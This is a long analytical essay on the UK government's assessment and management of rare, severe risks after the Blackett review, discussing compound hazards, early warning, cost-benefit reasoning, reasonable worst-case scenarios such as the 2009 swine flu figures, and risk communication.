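Five of the Blackett recommendations concern what government should do about a risk once officials have assessed it, and how much to spend: 11 (linked and compounding risks), 3 (warning systems), 4 and 6 (checking whether precautions work) and 2 (the balance of resources between rare, severe risks and others). The advice on preparation is fairly practical, but the advice on spending lacks detail, and the one diagram that supports it leaves out likelihood.

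### Linked and compounding risks

Linked risks share a cause but can do harm in places far apart. The Government Office for Science gives the example of the summer of 2010, when a stationary weather system over Russia brought drought and forest fires there and contributed to extreme rain in Pakistan. Heat and smoke killed about 56,000 people in Russia, according to NASA's *Extreme Russian Fires and Pakistan Floods Linked Meteorologically*. The floods affected about 20 million people and covered a fifth of Pakistan, according to *Forcings and Feedbacks on Convection in the 2010 Pakistan Flood* (2016). A later study, *Drivers behind the summer 2010 wave train leading to Russian heat wave*, reports that unusual sea temperatures that year made the atmospheric wave behind both disasters two to four times more likely in a climate model.

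Compounding risks are those whose effects add up in one place. A typhoon was passing over Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines when its eruption peaked on 15 June 1991. Rain soaked the falling ash, and roofs collapsed under the weight. The geologists Wolfe and Hoblitt put the deaths from the climactic eruption at 200 to 300. USGS's *Pinatubo 1991* gives a total of 847, which probably includes later deaths, and attributes a large proportion to collapsing roofs. According to PreventionWeb, the roofs would not have failed without the typhoon.

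Analysts find linked risks by starting with a cause and tracing all its effects, and compounding risks by starting with a place, or a part of a system, and asking which events could add up there. The National Risk Assessment scored each scenario separately and gave it to one department, so no department was clearly responsible for either kind of search.

Some disasters fit both definitions. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 cut off the Fukushima plant's outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded its backup generators. The earthquake produced these effects separately, but both did harm at the same site. Planners don't need to decide which definition applies as long as they notice that one event may disable both a protection and its backup.

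Such infrastructure dependencies are common in Britain. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, said in evidence for the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that other infrastructure also failed in 40% of the electricity failures his team simulated. About 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% relied on infrastructure that was at risk. The Government Office for Science also warned that a network may survive the random loss of many parts but fail if it loses one or two key ones. It said nobody understood well when a small failure would spread, and called for more research.

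### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

An assessor who has a probability for each of two hazards may be tempted to multiply them to find the chance of both. The correct formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose a coastal town has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a severe surge and a 1 in 100 chance of a long power cut. The storms that drive surges also bring down power lines. If half of all severe surges come with a long power cut, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times higher than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying the two chances as if they were independent.

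Liu and Bensi (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Typhoon-Induced Multi-Hazards in South Korea*, measured this effect at several coastal cities. For each city, they found the levels of storm surge, wind and rain that typhoons exceed once every ten years on average, then estimated how often a single typhoon would exceed all three.

| City | At least one of the three levels exceeded | All three exceeded in one typhoon |
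|---|---|---|
| Busan | Every 3.75 years | Every 116 years |
| Tongyeong | Every 4.25 years | Every 28 years |
| Wando | Every 4.75 years | Every 23 years |

If the three hazards were independent, typhoons would exceed all three levels only about once in 1,000 years. The hazards are more weakly correlated at Busan than at the other two cities, but even there, assuming independence makes such typhoons appear far too rare. Wando has fewer typhoons that exceed at least one level, but many more that exceed all three. The usable tide records began only in 2012, so the estimates are rough, but it seems unlikely that the true frequency at Wando is as low as once in 1,000 years.

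Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the combined risk, since a heatwave makes a snowstorm in the same week less likely. But the events that planners worry about happening together usually share a cause. For offshore structures, *On environmental contours for marine and coastal design* (2018) considers waves, wind and currents that each have a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a year. If they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million, and if they always occur together it is 1 in 100. Under one pipeline guideline, engineers who lack data on the combination should assume 100-year waves with a 10-year current, or 10-year waves with a 100-year current. Officials could use a similar rule for the NRA, for example by testing each severe scenario alongside a moderately bad version of another.

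None of this helps with combinations that nobody has thought of. *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024) lists choosing which hazards and drivers to include as one of the difficulties of modelling them.

### Early warning

The Government Office for Science warned that, with rare events in particular, an organisation may assess a risk, write a plan, consider the problem solved and then be surprised when the event happens years later. Monitoring can prevent this if the event has detectable precursors. Small tremors tend to come before a volcanic eruption, for example, but no one has found detectable precursors for earthquakes. The Office therefore asked departments to have firm procedures for monitoring such signs where they exist and for acting on them.

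The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines shows how much a warning can achieve. Local people felt earthquakes for two weeks before steam explosions began on 2 April, and the main eruption came ten weeks later. Philippine and American volcanologists forecast the main eruption, and the authorities evacuated the area. PreventionWeb credits the forecast with saving more than 5,000 lives and an estimated $250 million of property.

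Solar storms give much less time. The most dangerous kind, a coronal mass ejection, is a cloud of charged particles that takes one to four days to reach Earth. Its effect on power grids depends on its polarity, which forecasters learn only when it passes a satellite. Beddington said in the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020) that this leaves about 30 minutes to decide what to do. A grid operator might change how the network is running in that time but could not install a spare transformer, so the warning is useful only to people who have already prepared.

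Most warnings of rare events will also be false. Suppose a volcano has a 1 in 100 chance of erupting in a given year, and a warning signal appears in 90% of the years with an eruption and 5% of the years without one. The chance of an eruption when the signal appears is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Evacuating may well be right at 15%, but no eruption will follow about six times out of seven, and the public may stop listening. One of the review's annexes cites the social scientists Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon, who argued that major disasters develop over time in patterns that observers could recognise. The annex adds that the signs must be dependable enough to justify expensive and unpopular decisions.

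### Near misses and exercises

Departments have no experience of handling a disaster that has never happened, so the Government Office for Science suggested two other ways to learn. They could take a near miss and ask how well current plans would have worked if it had become a disaster, or they could study events that share some of the same effects.

Beddington said that in July 2012, while he was in office, forecasters spotted a large coronal mass ejection and learned only about eight hours before it was due that it would miss Earth. He said there had been "really very little preparation". Government later made some preparations. The Met Office set up a 24-hour space weather service, which Beddington had pressed for, and his successor, Walport, chaired a space weather exercise in July 2015.

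Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can also improve an estimate of likelihood. If a type of near miss occurs once in ten years and one in twenty becomes a disaster, the disaster should occur about once in 200 years. The one-in-twenty figure may be a guess, but it is often easier to investigate than the whole chain of events. Interpreting near misses is harder, because a department can treat a narrow escape as proof that its safeguards worked, and the review offers no test for whether safeguards or luck prevented the disaster.

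Exercises let officials test a plan without waiting for an emergency, but the review gives no advice on how difficult to make them. Marc Schelhase, a lecturer in defence studies at King's College London, told the House of Lords committee that an exercise should continue until the plan fails, since an exercise only slightly harder than normal business teaches little. Another witness, Karen Reddin, said organisations often identify lessons from an exercise but find it hard to act on them because of competing priorities.

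### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test works backwards from failure to find the point at which existing protection would stop holding, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether it would hold in a given scenario. Senior officials can then judge whether to strengthen that protection or spend the money on another risk.

If a region's hospitals have enough generator fuel for three days, planners only need to estimate the chance of a power cut that lasts longer, not the likelihood of every possible power cut. This makes the method attractive when the likelihood of the most extreme events is uncertain. It also helps planners compare investments. If a power cut long enough to exhaust the fuel is expected once in 50 years and a flood wall failure once in 1,000 years, buying more fuel is probably better than strengthening the wall, provided that the two failures would do similar harm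 and cost about the same to prevent.

A reverse stress test depends on knowing at what point a defence would fail, which is only an assumption until someone has inspected the defence. The spillway at Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire should have withstood a flood expected once in 10,000 years. In August 2019 it partly collapsed in a flood expected slightly more often than once in 100 years, according to David Balmforth, who led the independent review. The dam held, but 1,500 people had to leave their homes in Whaley Bridge. A reverse stress test based on the official design figure would have ranked Toddbrook among the safest assets in the country. Recommendation 4 is therefore more important than its brief treatment suggests.

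### Fukushima and designing for ignorance

A natural event may exceed the limits of even a well-inspected defence. Two of the review's annexes use Fukushima to argue that engineers should plan for what they don't know. Before 2011, engineers might have thought a tsunami as high as the one that hit the plant was inconceivable. If they had admitted how little anyone knew about such rare waves, the possible consequences would have been a reason to choose a design whose safety did not depend on how likely such waves were.

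The argument depends on a distinction between scientific and practical rigour. A scientist may set aside a question that existing methods cannot answer, but an engineer cannot, because the wave will hit the plant whether or not anyone understands it. Practical rigour therefore means including everything relevant, even what the engineer can describe only in words. The annex rejects the attitude "OK we'll sort this out if it happens".

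For Fukushima, this means changing the kind of protection as well as the amount. A sea wall works only up to its own height, so its designer must estimate the largest wave. The review's alternative, cooling by convection to the sea, would also have worked if a fire or a mistake had cut the power. Its designer would not have needed to foresee what caused the power loss.

Engineers cannot follow the annexes' advice to think through "every possibility". The annexes also leave out the cost of the alternative design and the ways it might fail, such as debris blocking the flow of seawater. A narrower and more useful rule is that designers should work out what state a system will be in when its protection fails, and make that state as safe as they can afford. The review also includes a cheaper option from ground engineering, which is to monitor conditions closely and respond as they change. This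 option requires enough time between the first evidence of a hazard and the need to act, and there was not enough at Fukushima.

### What the cost diagram leaves out

The Government Office for Science recommends using a cost-benefit analysis to decide how much protection to buy, and illustrates this with a graph. One line shows the cost of repairing the damage from events of increasing impact, and another shows the cost of preventing it. According to the accompanying text, mitigation stops being economically reasonable where the lines cross.

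This compares a payment that government is certain to make with damage that may never happen, and neither axis shows how likely that damage is. Leaving out likelihood may matter little for frequent events, because a wall on a river that floods every year will soon save as much as it cost. But for the rare events the review covers, leaving it out can reverse the conclusion about whether the spending is worthwhile.

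Suppose an event would do £10 billion of damage and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. A £4 billion defence would prevent all the damage and last 50 years. The expected loss over that time is

£10 billion × 1/200 × 50 = £2.5 billion

| Cost of doing nothing | Amount | Is a £4 billion defence cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the event happens once | £10 billion | Yes |
| Expected loss over 50 years | £2.5 billion | No |
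| Expected loss, discounted at 3.5% a year | £1.2 billion | No |

The graph's logic supports building the defence, but the defence would cost more than the loss it would prevent on average. The event has a 78% chance of never happening in the 50 years, and the defence would pay for itself on average only if the annual chance were above 1 in 125.

Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. This further weakens the case, because government pays for the defence now and avoids the damage later. The *Green Book*, the Treasury's guide to appraising projects, requires discounting. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords committee that the method was "not suited to insurance risk of the kind we are talking about". The committee agreed that the discount rates discouraged spending on prevention. Discounting is sound in principle, since money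 not spent on a sea wall can do good elsewhere in the meantime, but a department that used it and considered no other reason to build would seldom protect anyone against a rare disaster.

In its caveats about the graph, the review says that a defence may leave some damage, may reduce the harm from events larger than it was built for, and may have side benefits, such as buildings that last longer. Officials may also find both costs hard to estimate in advance, and the approach may not suit some risks. These caveats can change the result. If the £4 billion defence stopped only 80% of the damage, its expected benefit would fall to £2 billion. But if it also prevented a £500 million flood that would otherwise come every ten years, it would save another £2.5 billion. The total of £4.5 billion would justify the cost before discounting, and more than half of it would come from ordinary floods.

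### When is it worth paying more than the expected loss?

People who insure their houses pay more than their expected loss, because losing a house would hurt them far more than the premiums do. The same reasoning applies to a country only if the loss is large relative to its income. Economists often assume that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, a country with an income of £2 trillion should treat a £10 billion loss as barely worse than its cash value, because it loses only 0.5% of its income. If it lost half its income, the harm would be 39% greater than the cash value implies. Risk aversion therefore matters more for the most extreme catastrophes. It is a weak reason for a national government to buy the £4 billion defence, though it would be a strong one for a town that had to bear the whole loss itself.

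Irreversible harm is usually a better reason. The graph includes the cost of repair, but repair cannot bring back the dead or quickly restore contaminated land. Analysts can put a money value on a life, as government does when planning roads, but the review rightly says that ministers must also weigh social, ethical and political considerations.

Benefits shared across several risks may matter most in practice. Backup generators help in a flood, a solar storm or a cyber attack, so their value is the sum of the losses they would prevent in each. Assigning every risk in the NRA to a separate department makes this sum hard to see, since each department will compare the full price with only its own share of the benefit.

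The Lords committee cited research that found reducing disaster risk brings benefits worth about four times its cost on average. This supports spending more in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular project is worth funding. The defence in the example would return about 60p for each pound spent if it had no other benefits, and the average probably comes from projects that someone already had good reason to choose.

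### Why did the review give no rule for dividing the money?

Recommendation 2 does not specify the best balance of resources or how to identify it. The closest the review comes to a rule is a brief mention of the nuclear industry's practice of reducing risk until the money could do more good elsewhere, but it does not explain how to measure that good.

Economists' standard answer is to move money between risks until the last pound spent on each prevents the same expected harm. This is hard to do when the chance of a disaster is uncertain. Suppose £10 million would save two lives on the roads, or would buy equipment that saves 1,000 lives if a rare disaster happens before the equipment wears out. The equipment saves ten lives on average if the chance of the disaster in that time is 1 in 100, but only a tenth of a life if the chance is 1 in 10,000. It is the better choice only if the chance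 is above 1 in 500, and experts may be unable to say whether it is.

The review does not explain why it stopped short of a rule, but another reason may be that it treats managing a risk as a separate task from assessing it, one that needs different expertise. The NRA's procedures also left high impact, low probability risks to ministers. The Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of the November 2010 discussion similarly describes analysts as building the model and managers as deciding whether to accept the risk. A panel of scientists and insurers had no authority to decide whether to spend money on a flood barrier or on preventing road deaths.

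The review could have left that decision to ministers and still recommended that departments report the probability at which each major precaution would become worthwhile, such as the 1 in 125 for the defence above. Ministers who declined to pay for a precaution would then have had to judge that the probability was lower than that, or that other considerations mattered more.

### Where the money went

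Nine years after the panel met, both former chief scientists told the House of Lords that the assessment was not guiding spending. Beddington said that if anyone compared the resources applied to each risk with the level of risk, "they would not be well correlated". Walport thought the main weakness was that government had used the assessment to manage emergencies and clear up afterwards, but too little to prevent them. He suspected that the security services were better at preventing attacks than civil departments were at preventing natural disasters. Both men had worked closely with the assessment, but neither gave figures.

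They blamed the way government pays for precautions. The department responsible for a risk has to fund them from a budget with more immediate demands on it. Walport's example was the National Health Service, which he called "really the national disease service" because its daily work is treating people who are already ill. Recent experience also distorts priorities. As GCSA during a period of floods, he found it difficult to persuade people to invest in protection against drought.

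Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the Lords committee that no government has an incentive to prepare for a disaster that will probably not happen during its term. A disaster with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year has about a 2.5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament. A minister who spends heavily on defences against it will therefore almost certainly leave office before they show any visible benefit.

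Beddington suggested separate funding for the risks in the register, matched to their position on the matrix. This would protect the money from a department's daily pressures, but a risk's position on the matrix is a poor guide to how much to spend, because it doesn't show how much of the risk money can remove. Beddington pointed out that nobody can prevent a solar storm or heavy snow, so spending on those can only reduce the damage. A fund matched to the matrix would also carry over its errors, including the averaged impact scores he had criticised earlier in the session.

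## What is a reasonable worst case, and how bad should it be?

A flood can range from a few wet cellars to a city under water, and each version has its own likelihood and impact. UK planners score only one version of each risk, the reasonable worst case. Their choice of version affects where the risk sits on the matrix relative to others, any budget matched to it, and how many pumps, beds or generators government thinks it needs.

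### What the term means

In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Gavin Barwell read out the definition that the government gave the Commons Science and Technology Committee. A reasonable worst case is "the worst that might realistically happen". It excludes scenarios so improbable that planning for them would probably use a disproportionate share of resources. Planners who prepare for it should have a high probability of coping if the hazard occurs.

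The 2020 public register used a shorter definition, "the worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk", after discounting highly unlikely variations. Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the House of Lords in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that it was unclear what this meant. The 2020 definition also mentions only plausibility, whereas the earlier one takes account of what preparation would cost. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population might be plausible but cost too much to prepare for in full, so it could meet the 2020 definition but not the earlier one.

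Both definitions describe a tool for deciding how much capability to build. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which came out of a review of the national assessment's methods for the Cabinet Office, calls the scenario an illustration of "a high threshold for preparation". An engineer can design a bridge to carry a queue of loaded lorries without forecasting that one will form. Similarly, an emergency milder than the scenario does not show that the scenario was wrong.

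### How officials build one

The House of Lords committee's 2021 report has a diagram of the process, which runs in five steps:

1. A government department identifies a risk in its area.
2. The department writes the scenario, after consulting experts, its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry.
3. Independent expert groups, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat assembles, review the scenario.
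4. The department fills in an assessment template, including scores for likelihood and impact.
5. The GCSA, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers review all the assessments and sign them off.

Outside experts can therefore challenge a scenario before anyone scores it. But the department that writes the scenario must also prepare for it, so it has a reason to make the scenario milder, or more severe if it wants money. Hilton reports that people he interviewed, mostly current or former civil servants, suspected departments of overplaying or underplaying risks in this way. The diagram also sets no target likelihood, so one department can choose a much rarer scenario than another.

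Some scenarios come from multiplying a few pessimistic assumptions. Guidance on pandemic flu that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those would die. For 60 million people, that gives

60 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

The guidance warned that such high rates of illness and death were relatively unlikely to occur together. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of being that high, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 400. A third independent assumption with the same probability would make it 1 in 8,000. However, a toll as large as 750,000 deaths is more likely than the plan's particular combination, because other combinations could also produce it, for example if a quarter of the population fell ill and 5% of those died.

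### Severe space weather

The government relied on outside scientists to describe the hazard from solar storms, and in 2011 they had few precedents to work from. The largest well-documented storm, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraph systems around the world. A smaller one in 1989 cut off Quebec's electricity for about nine hours. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons committee, told MPs that nobody really knew what another Carrington event would do to the national grid, satellites or aircraft electronics. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, agreed that the effects needed more study.

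Mike Hapgood and other space scientists drew up scenarios for the national assessment and explained their reasoning in a 2021 paper. They began with the physical conditions that cause damage. The most important one for the grid is how fast the Earth's magnetic field changes, because a changing field drives unwanted currents through power lines and transformers. For satellites and aircraft, it is the amount of high-energy radiation. They wrote a separate scenario for each kind of infrastructure, so that officials could ask its operators what would fail. They also treated the scenarios as a set, because one storm could produce many of these conditions within days.

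This approach lets planners give the worst case a return period, the average time between events at least as severe. A storm with a return period of 100 years has about a 2% chance of occurring in any two years and a 5% chance in any five. Estimating the strength of such a storm is harder, because detailed magnetic records go back only decades. Scientists have to extrapolate from smaller storms, which always leaves uncertainty about the most extreme ones.

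Even when a storm is well described, the harm it would do remains uncertain. The 2020 register's matrix, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reprinted, places severe space weather at the middle of five impact levels. One indicator for that level is a power cut of more than 18 hours for over 300,000 consumers. The Lords committee warned that severe space weather could put much of the technology society relies on out of action for weeks or longer. The two assessments are not directly comparable, because the register's level combines several kinds of harm, but they suggest quite different ideas of how bad a storm to plan for.

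### The 65,000 deaths of July 2009

Swine flu was the most public test of the reasonable worst case before the Blackett review. Dame Deirdre Hine chaired the official review of the response, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. When the first UK cases appeared on 27 April 2009, the national plan allowed for between 55,500 and 750,000 deaths. The plan was written mainly with bird flu in mind, and early reports from Mexico also suggested a high death rate.

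On 29 June the government's scientific advisory group urgently asked its modellers for new planning figures. Planners received them on 16 July, and Sir Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer for England, presented them to the press the same day. The new reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths, less than a tenth of the old one. About 30 people in the UK had died by then. According to Hine, Donaldson took great care to explain that these were planning figures, not predictions. Some journalists reported this responsibly, but the impression spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

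Officials released lower figures on 3 September and 22 October. The July figure was roughly 140 times the final death toll of about 460. That gap alone is not a fair criticism of a planning limit, because in July there were few cases to learn from and a more dangerous second wave was possible. The modellers also did not know how many people had been infected, because many had mild symptoms they didn't report or no symptoms at all. If 30 people die and doctors know of 3,000 cases, the disease seems to kill 1% of those it infects, but if 300,000 people were actually infected, it kills 0.01%.

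Two pieces of evidence to the Commons committee are more damaging. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose group worked on the estimates, described "a three to four week lag" between new reasonable worst cases and their release, while the Department of Health and Cabinet Office approved them. The public was hearing figures the modellers had already replaced. Donaldson told the committee that his own "back of the envelope" calculation had suggested no more than a thousand deaths. He said he could hardly dissent from the larger figure because his own was not the scientifically agreed one.

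Barwell concluded that Donaldson had used a number he had no confidence in. This may go too far, because a rough estimate of the likely toll and a cautious limit for planners can both be sound. But ministers needed to hear both. Some of Hine's interviewees complained that advice to ministers reflected the modellers' view and left out public health staff who were dealing with patients and could perhaps judge better how dangerous the virus was. Input from those staff would have been the kind of expert challenge that the Blackett panel later recommended for the NRA.

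The 65,000 figure was still useful to planners. In May 2009, a Home Office assessment of arrangements for handling the dead found concerns in some areas about coping with even 55,000 deaths. By August, every region in England and Wales had a plan for 65,000. PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, a trade press report on the Commons inquiry, records the MPs' view that the figure helped emergency responders, although it led to sensational headlines.

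### Did officials choose a death rate the NHS could cope with?

The committee had a more serious complaint about how officials had set the worst case. Miller told the Commons that it assumed 2% of those infected would die, based on the 1918 pandemic, although bird flu had a far higher death rate. The committee had heard that officials used 2% because the NHS could not plan for anything like the bird flu rate. In Miller's view, they had based the scenario on "the need to determine how much to spend on planning" instead of the best evidence.

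The doubt had also come from inside government. Ferguson recalled that Beddington and his predecessor as GCSA, Sir David King, had challenged the modellers by pointing out that bird flu killed 60% of the people known to have caught it.

Miller's 2% probably refers to the pre-outbreak plan, which used a similar rate, and not to the July figure. At a 2% death rate, 65,000 deaths would mean only 3.25 million infections, or about one person in twenty, which is very low for a worst case. If half the population had fallen ill, 65,000 deaths would imply a death rate of about 0.2%. The charge that the scenario was fitted to the NHS therefore applies to the plan for a severe pandemic, not to the modellers' revised figures for swine flu.

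Planners had some good reasons not to assume a 60% death rate. The figure covers known cases, and doctors are more likely to notice severe ones. A flu virus might also become less deadly as it adapted to spread between people, but planners could not count on that. An official description of the risk, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), states that there is no known association between how easily a flu virus spreads and how severe it is. It concludes that pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" are possible. If half of 60 million people fell ill and 10% of the sick died, the death toll would be 3 million, four times the worst case in the plan.

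### What did the Blackett panel think of the concept?

MPs expected the Blackett review to deal with these complaints, and the government had told the committee it would look at the review's conclusions. In the September 2011 debate, Maude said the panel had considered the reasonable worst case and, like the government, believed it was essential for planning and building capability. He added that the panel wanted more thought given to using it in public, where a most likely case might be more useful.

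The published report does not contain that view. None of its eleven recommendations mentions the reasonable worst case. The Government Office for Science uses the term in the annex on the NRA to label the "challenging yet plausible" scenarios that departments submit. The main text discusses worst cases more generally and says they are hard to compare across risks. It also repeats existing guidance that officials should distinguish a worst case from what they expect. Recommendations 5 and 10, on probabilistic analysis and supplementary approaches, could improve a reasonable worst case, but neither addresses whether government should keep using one.

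Maude spoke about four months before publication. He may have been describing the panel's discussions, or a draft that officials later changed, but no available source explains the difference. His statement is reasonable evidence of what ministers understood the panel to think, but it can't replace a recommendation. The MPs who had waited for the review did not get a published answer from it.

### One scenario for many possible disasters

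Ferguson told the MPs that nobody can define a reasonable worst case objectively, and the Lords committee agreed that it is a subjective judgement. This would matter less if all departments made the judgement in the same way, but Hilton doubted that they did. He calculated that the financial crisis in the 2020 register was about 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than one in another government estimate. Smaller crises should be more common than larger ones, so at least one of the estimates was probably wrong, or they described different things.

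Independent reviewers can catch some of these inconsistencies. A better remedy would be for every department to state its estimate of the probability of an event at least as bad as its scenario. The estimates would still be subjective, but ministers could see whether they were comparing a once-in-50-years flood with a once-in-5,000-years pandemic.

A single scenario can also make a risk look less likely than it is because, as the Royal Academy of Engineering warned, it can hide the combined likelihood of many variations. Suppose a particular flood in London has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, and nine other cities each have the same chance of an equally bad flood. If the floods are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 in 50. A department that scored only the London flood would understate the chance of a disastrous urban flood by a factor of about ten.

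Defenders of the method assume that a country prepared for the worst case can also handle anything milder. This is often true of stockpiles and hospital beds, but was less true of decisions during the 2009 pandemic. Hine found that the national plan had not sufficiently considered a much milder pandemic, and she heard that the response had at times seemed to follow the plan instead of the virus. Bradley and Roussos made a related criticism after Covid-19, arguing in *Following the Science* that focusing on one worst case deprives decision-makers of crucial information.

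The method also leaves out the far end of the tail. Take an invented pandemic risk with four possible death tolls:

| Deaths if a pandemic occurs | Chance | Contribution to average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

If officials discount the last row as highly unlikely, their reasonable worst case is 100,000 deaths. But that row accounts for 39% of the average of 25,600 deaths, more than any other row. The scale also stops at grade 5, a cap Lord Rees criticised, so it doesn't distinguish between the most severe events. Hilton extended the scale in the same steps and found that Covid-19 would have been a 7 or 8, and the 2008–09 financial crisis a 7.

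The assessment should include a disaster that kills a million people, despite the usual objection that no government can prepare fully for one. That objection is a good reason not to buy everything such a disaster would require, but some preparations are cheap, and ministers cannot consider them if the scenario excludes the disaster.

### How much should cost count?

Cost does have a proper place in deciding how much capability to build. Suppose that keeping one more hospital bed in reserve for ten years costs £10,000, and that a patient who needs a bed and can't get one suffers harm worth £1 million. The bed is worth paying for if the chance of needing it in those ten years is above

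£10,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 1%

Government should therefore add beds until the chance that patients will outnumber them falls to 1%. If each bed cost £100,000, it should stop at 10%, which means planning for a milder emergency.

This suggests that the severity of a planning scenario should depend on which preparation the government is considering. Intensive care beds are expensive, so it may be worth buying only enough for a fairly severe pandemic. A written plan for recruiting retired nurses costs very little, so it is worth having one for a pandemic ten times worse. A single reasonable worst case for each risk is too severe for some decisions and too mild for others.

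However, cost is not evidence of how likely a severe pandemic is. If officials reduce a scenario because the NHS could not cope with it, and then put the reduced version on the matrix, the risk looks smaller because the country is unprepared for it. Hilton made this objection to the flu scenario, and it seems to me the most damaging one, because it affects every comparison ministers draw from the matrix.

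Hine separated the two judgements. She took no position on what the worst case should be, and asked the GCSA and the health departments to set up a working group on how to calculate planning scenarios. She recommended that ministers decide how many deaths the country should plan to manage. She thought it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply that responders could cope with many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for.

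Guidance for local planners, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also published, took this approach. It kept the scenario of 750,000 deaths but set local services the aim of coping with 210,000 to 315,000, as far as reasonably practicable. Anything worse would need national support. These figures show the size of the gap in local capacity, which a reduced worst case would have hidden.

### Several scenarios, a most likely case or a full distribution

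The alternatives to a single reasonable worst case differ in what they would tell a minister about the invented pandemic above.

| Method | What the minister would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | 100,000 deaths | Omits the 1% chance of a million |
| Most likely case | 1,000 deaths | Omits the 40% chance of at least 20,000 |
| Several scenarios | For example 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 deaths | Does not show how likely each is, unless officials add probabilities |
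| Full distribution | All four outcomes and their chances | Can make guesses look precise |

The Commons committee wanted government to use most likely scenarios, and Donaldson's rough estimate shows their appeal, since it was far closer to the final toll than the official figure. But it would be reckless to base capability on them. In this example, a health service that prepared for 1,000 deaths would face at least 20,000 in four pandemics out of ten. The most likely case is better used alongside the worst case, to remind ministers and the public that they will probably face something milder.

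Of the four methods, only a full distribution lets officials calculate an average loss or the 1% cut-off for hospital beds. It is also the hardest to produce, and for a new virus, a smooth curve could hide how little anyone knew about the most extreme outcomes.

Using several scenarios for each risk is a workable compromise, and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended it. For floods, it suggested varying the place, duration, depth and knock-on failures of power and transport. These variations matter because a long rural flood and a sudden urban one require different equipment. The Academy acknowledged that a broader set of scenarios would need adequate resources. Local planners already struggled to keep up with changes to the assessment, and three scenarios for each of the roughly 130 risks in the 2019 assessment would mean almost 400 to write and review. Officials could limit the work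 by adding a scenario only where it would change what someone should buy or do.

The Academy also proposed a more radical method, which it tested on flooding with stakeholders including the environment department and the Environment Agency. Officials would still explore several scenarios for each risk, but they would plot its impact against how well prepared the country is and treat likelihood as secondary. A severe risk with poor preparations would stand out even if nobody could agree on its probability. Poor preparation would raise a risk's priority, which avoids the error of making a risk look smaller because the NHS cannot cope with it. However, a country is unprepared for many terrible events, so officials would still need to consider likelihood when deciding which to prioritise.

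## How should rare, severe risks be explained to ministers and the public?

In July 2009 many people mistook a planning limit of 65,000 swine flu deaths for a forecast. To address such problems, recommendation 7 of the Blackett review asks government to work more closely with risk communication experts and behavioural scientists. The advice behind it fills about two pages and is mostly sensible, but the Government Office for Science cited very little research for it. Later experiments support parts of the advice and give a clearer idea of which wording works.

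### The review's advice

Advisers should explain a risk to ministers and senior officials in the vocabulary of the organisation they are addressing, and early enough for it to compete with other demands on the budget. They should also present it so that senior people feel comfortable challenging the experts. A minister who cannot check a model can still ask what would have to be true for the answer to be ten times worse. The Office thought that working through scenarios or exercises could also make senior people more aware of a risk.

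Advisers should also say what they don't know. The Office pointed out that it is easy to explain that some evidence is missing, but harder to explain how that affects the assessment. During the ash crisis, for example, the useful point for a minister was that, without a safe limit for engines, nobody could say when flights would resume.

For the public, the review endorsed existing government guidance to be a consistent and trusted source, be open about what is unknown, separate worst cases from what is expected, give regular updates, and tell people what they can do. It added that government often doesn't know what people expect in a crisis, such as how soon the power should come back after a storm, and proposed surveys to find out.

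The review also claimed that people tend to neglect severe risks in favour of milder, more probable ones. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) offers some support for this, citing an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. It describes a cycle in which people ignore a danger, give it great attention after a disaster, and then forget it again. If so, ministers and the public will be most willing to pay for protection soon after a disaster or a near miss.

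### Chernobyl and the M40 minibus crash

The review's two examples of public reaction are weaker than its advice. In the first, the Office said that media coverage of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion amplified fears of radiation and so contributed to hopelessness in Ukraine and neighbouring countries. It linked this hopelessness to high rates of alcoholism and smoking, which it said had harmed health far more than the radiation had.

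The review's only source for its Chernobyl example is a 2011 article in *Nature*, and each step of the argument needs its own evidence. Evacuation and the loss of a home could cause hopelessness even without alarming news coverage. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after the accident, and the hardship that followed could also have led people to drink. Separating these causes would require comparing places with similar hardship but different levels of alarm, and the review cites no such comparison. People also drank and smoked before 1986, so the total harm from both habits doesn't measure what the accident added. Fear can plausibly damage health after a nuclear accident, but the example doesn't establish how much damage the coverage did or what officials should have said instead.

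The other example is a minibus crash on the M40 motorway in 1993 that killed 13 people, 12 of them children. It eventually led to calls for compulsory seat belts in minibuses and coaches. The Office contrasted the crash with the 5,217 deaths on British roads in 1990, or 14.3 a day, to show that people react more strongly to deaths in one event than to the same number of separate deaths.
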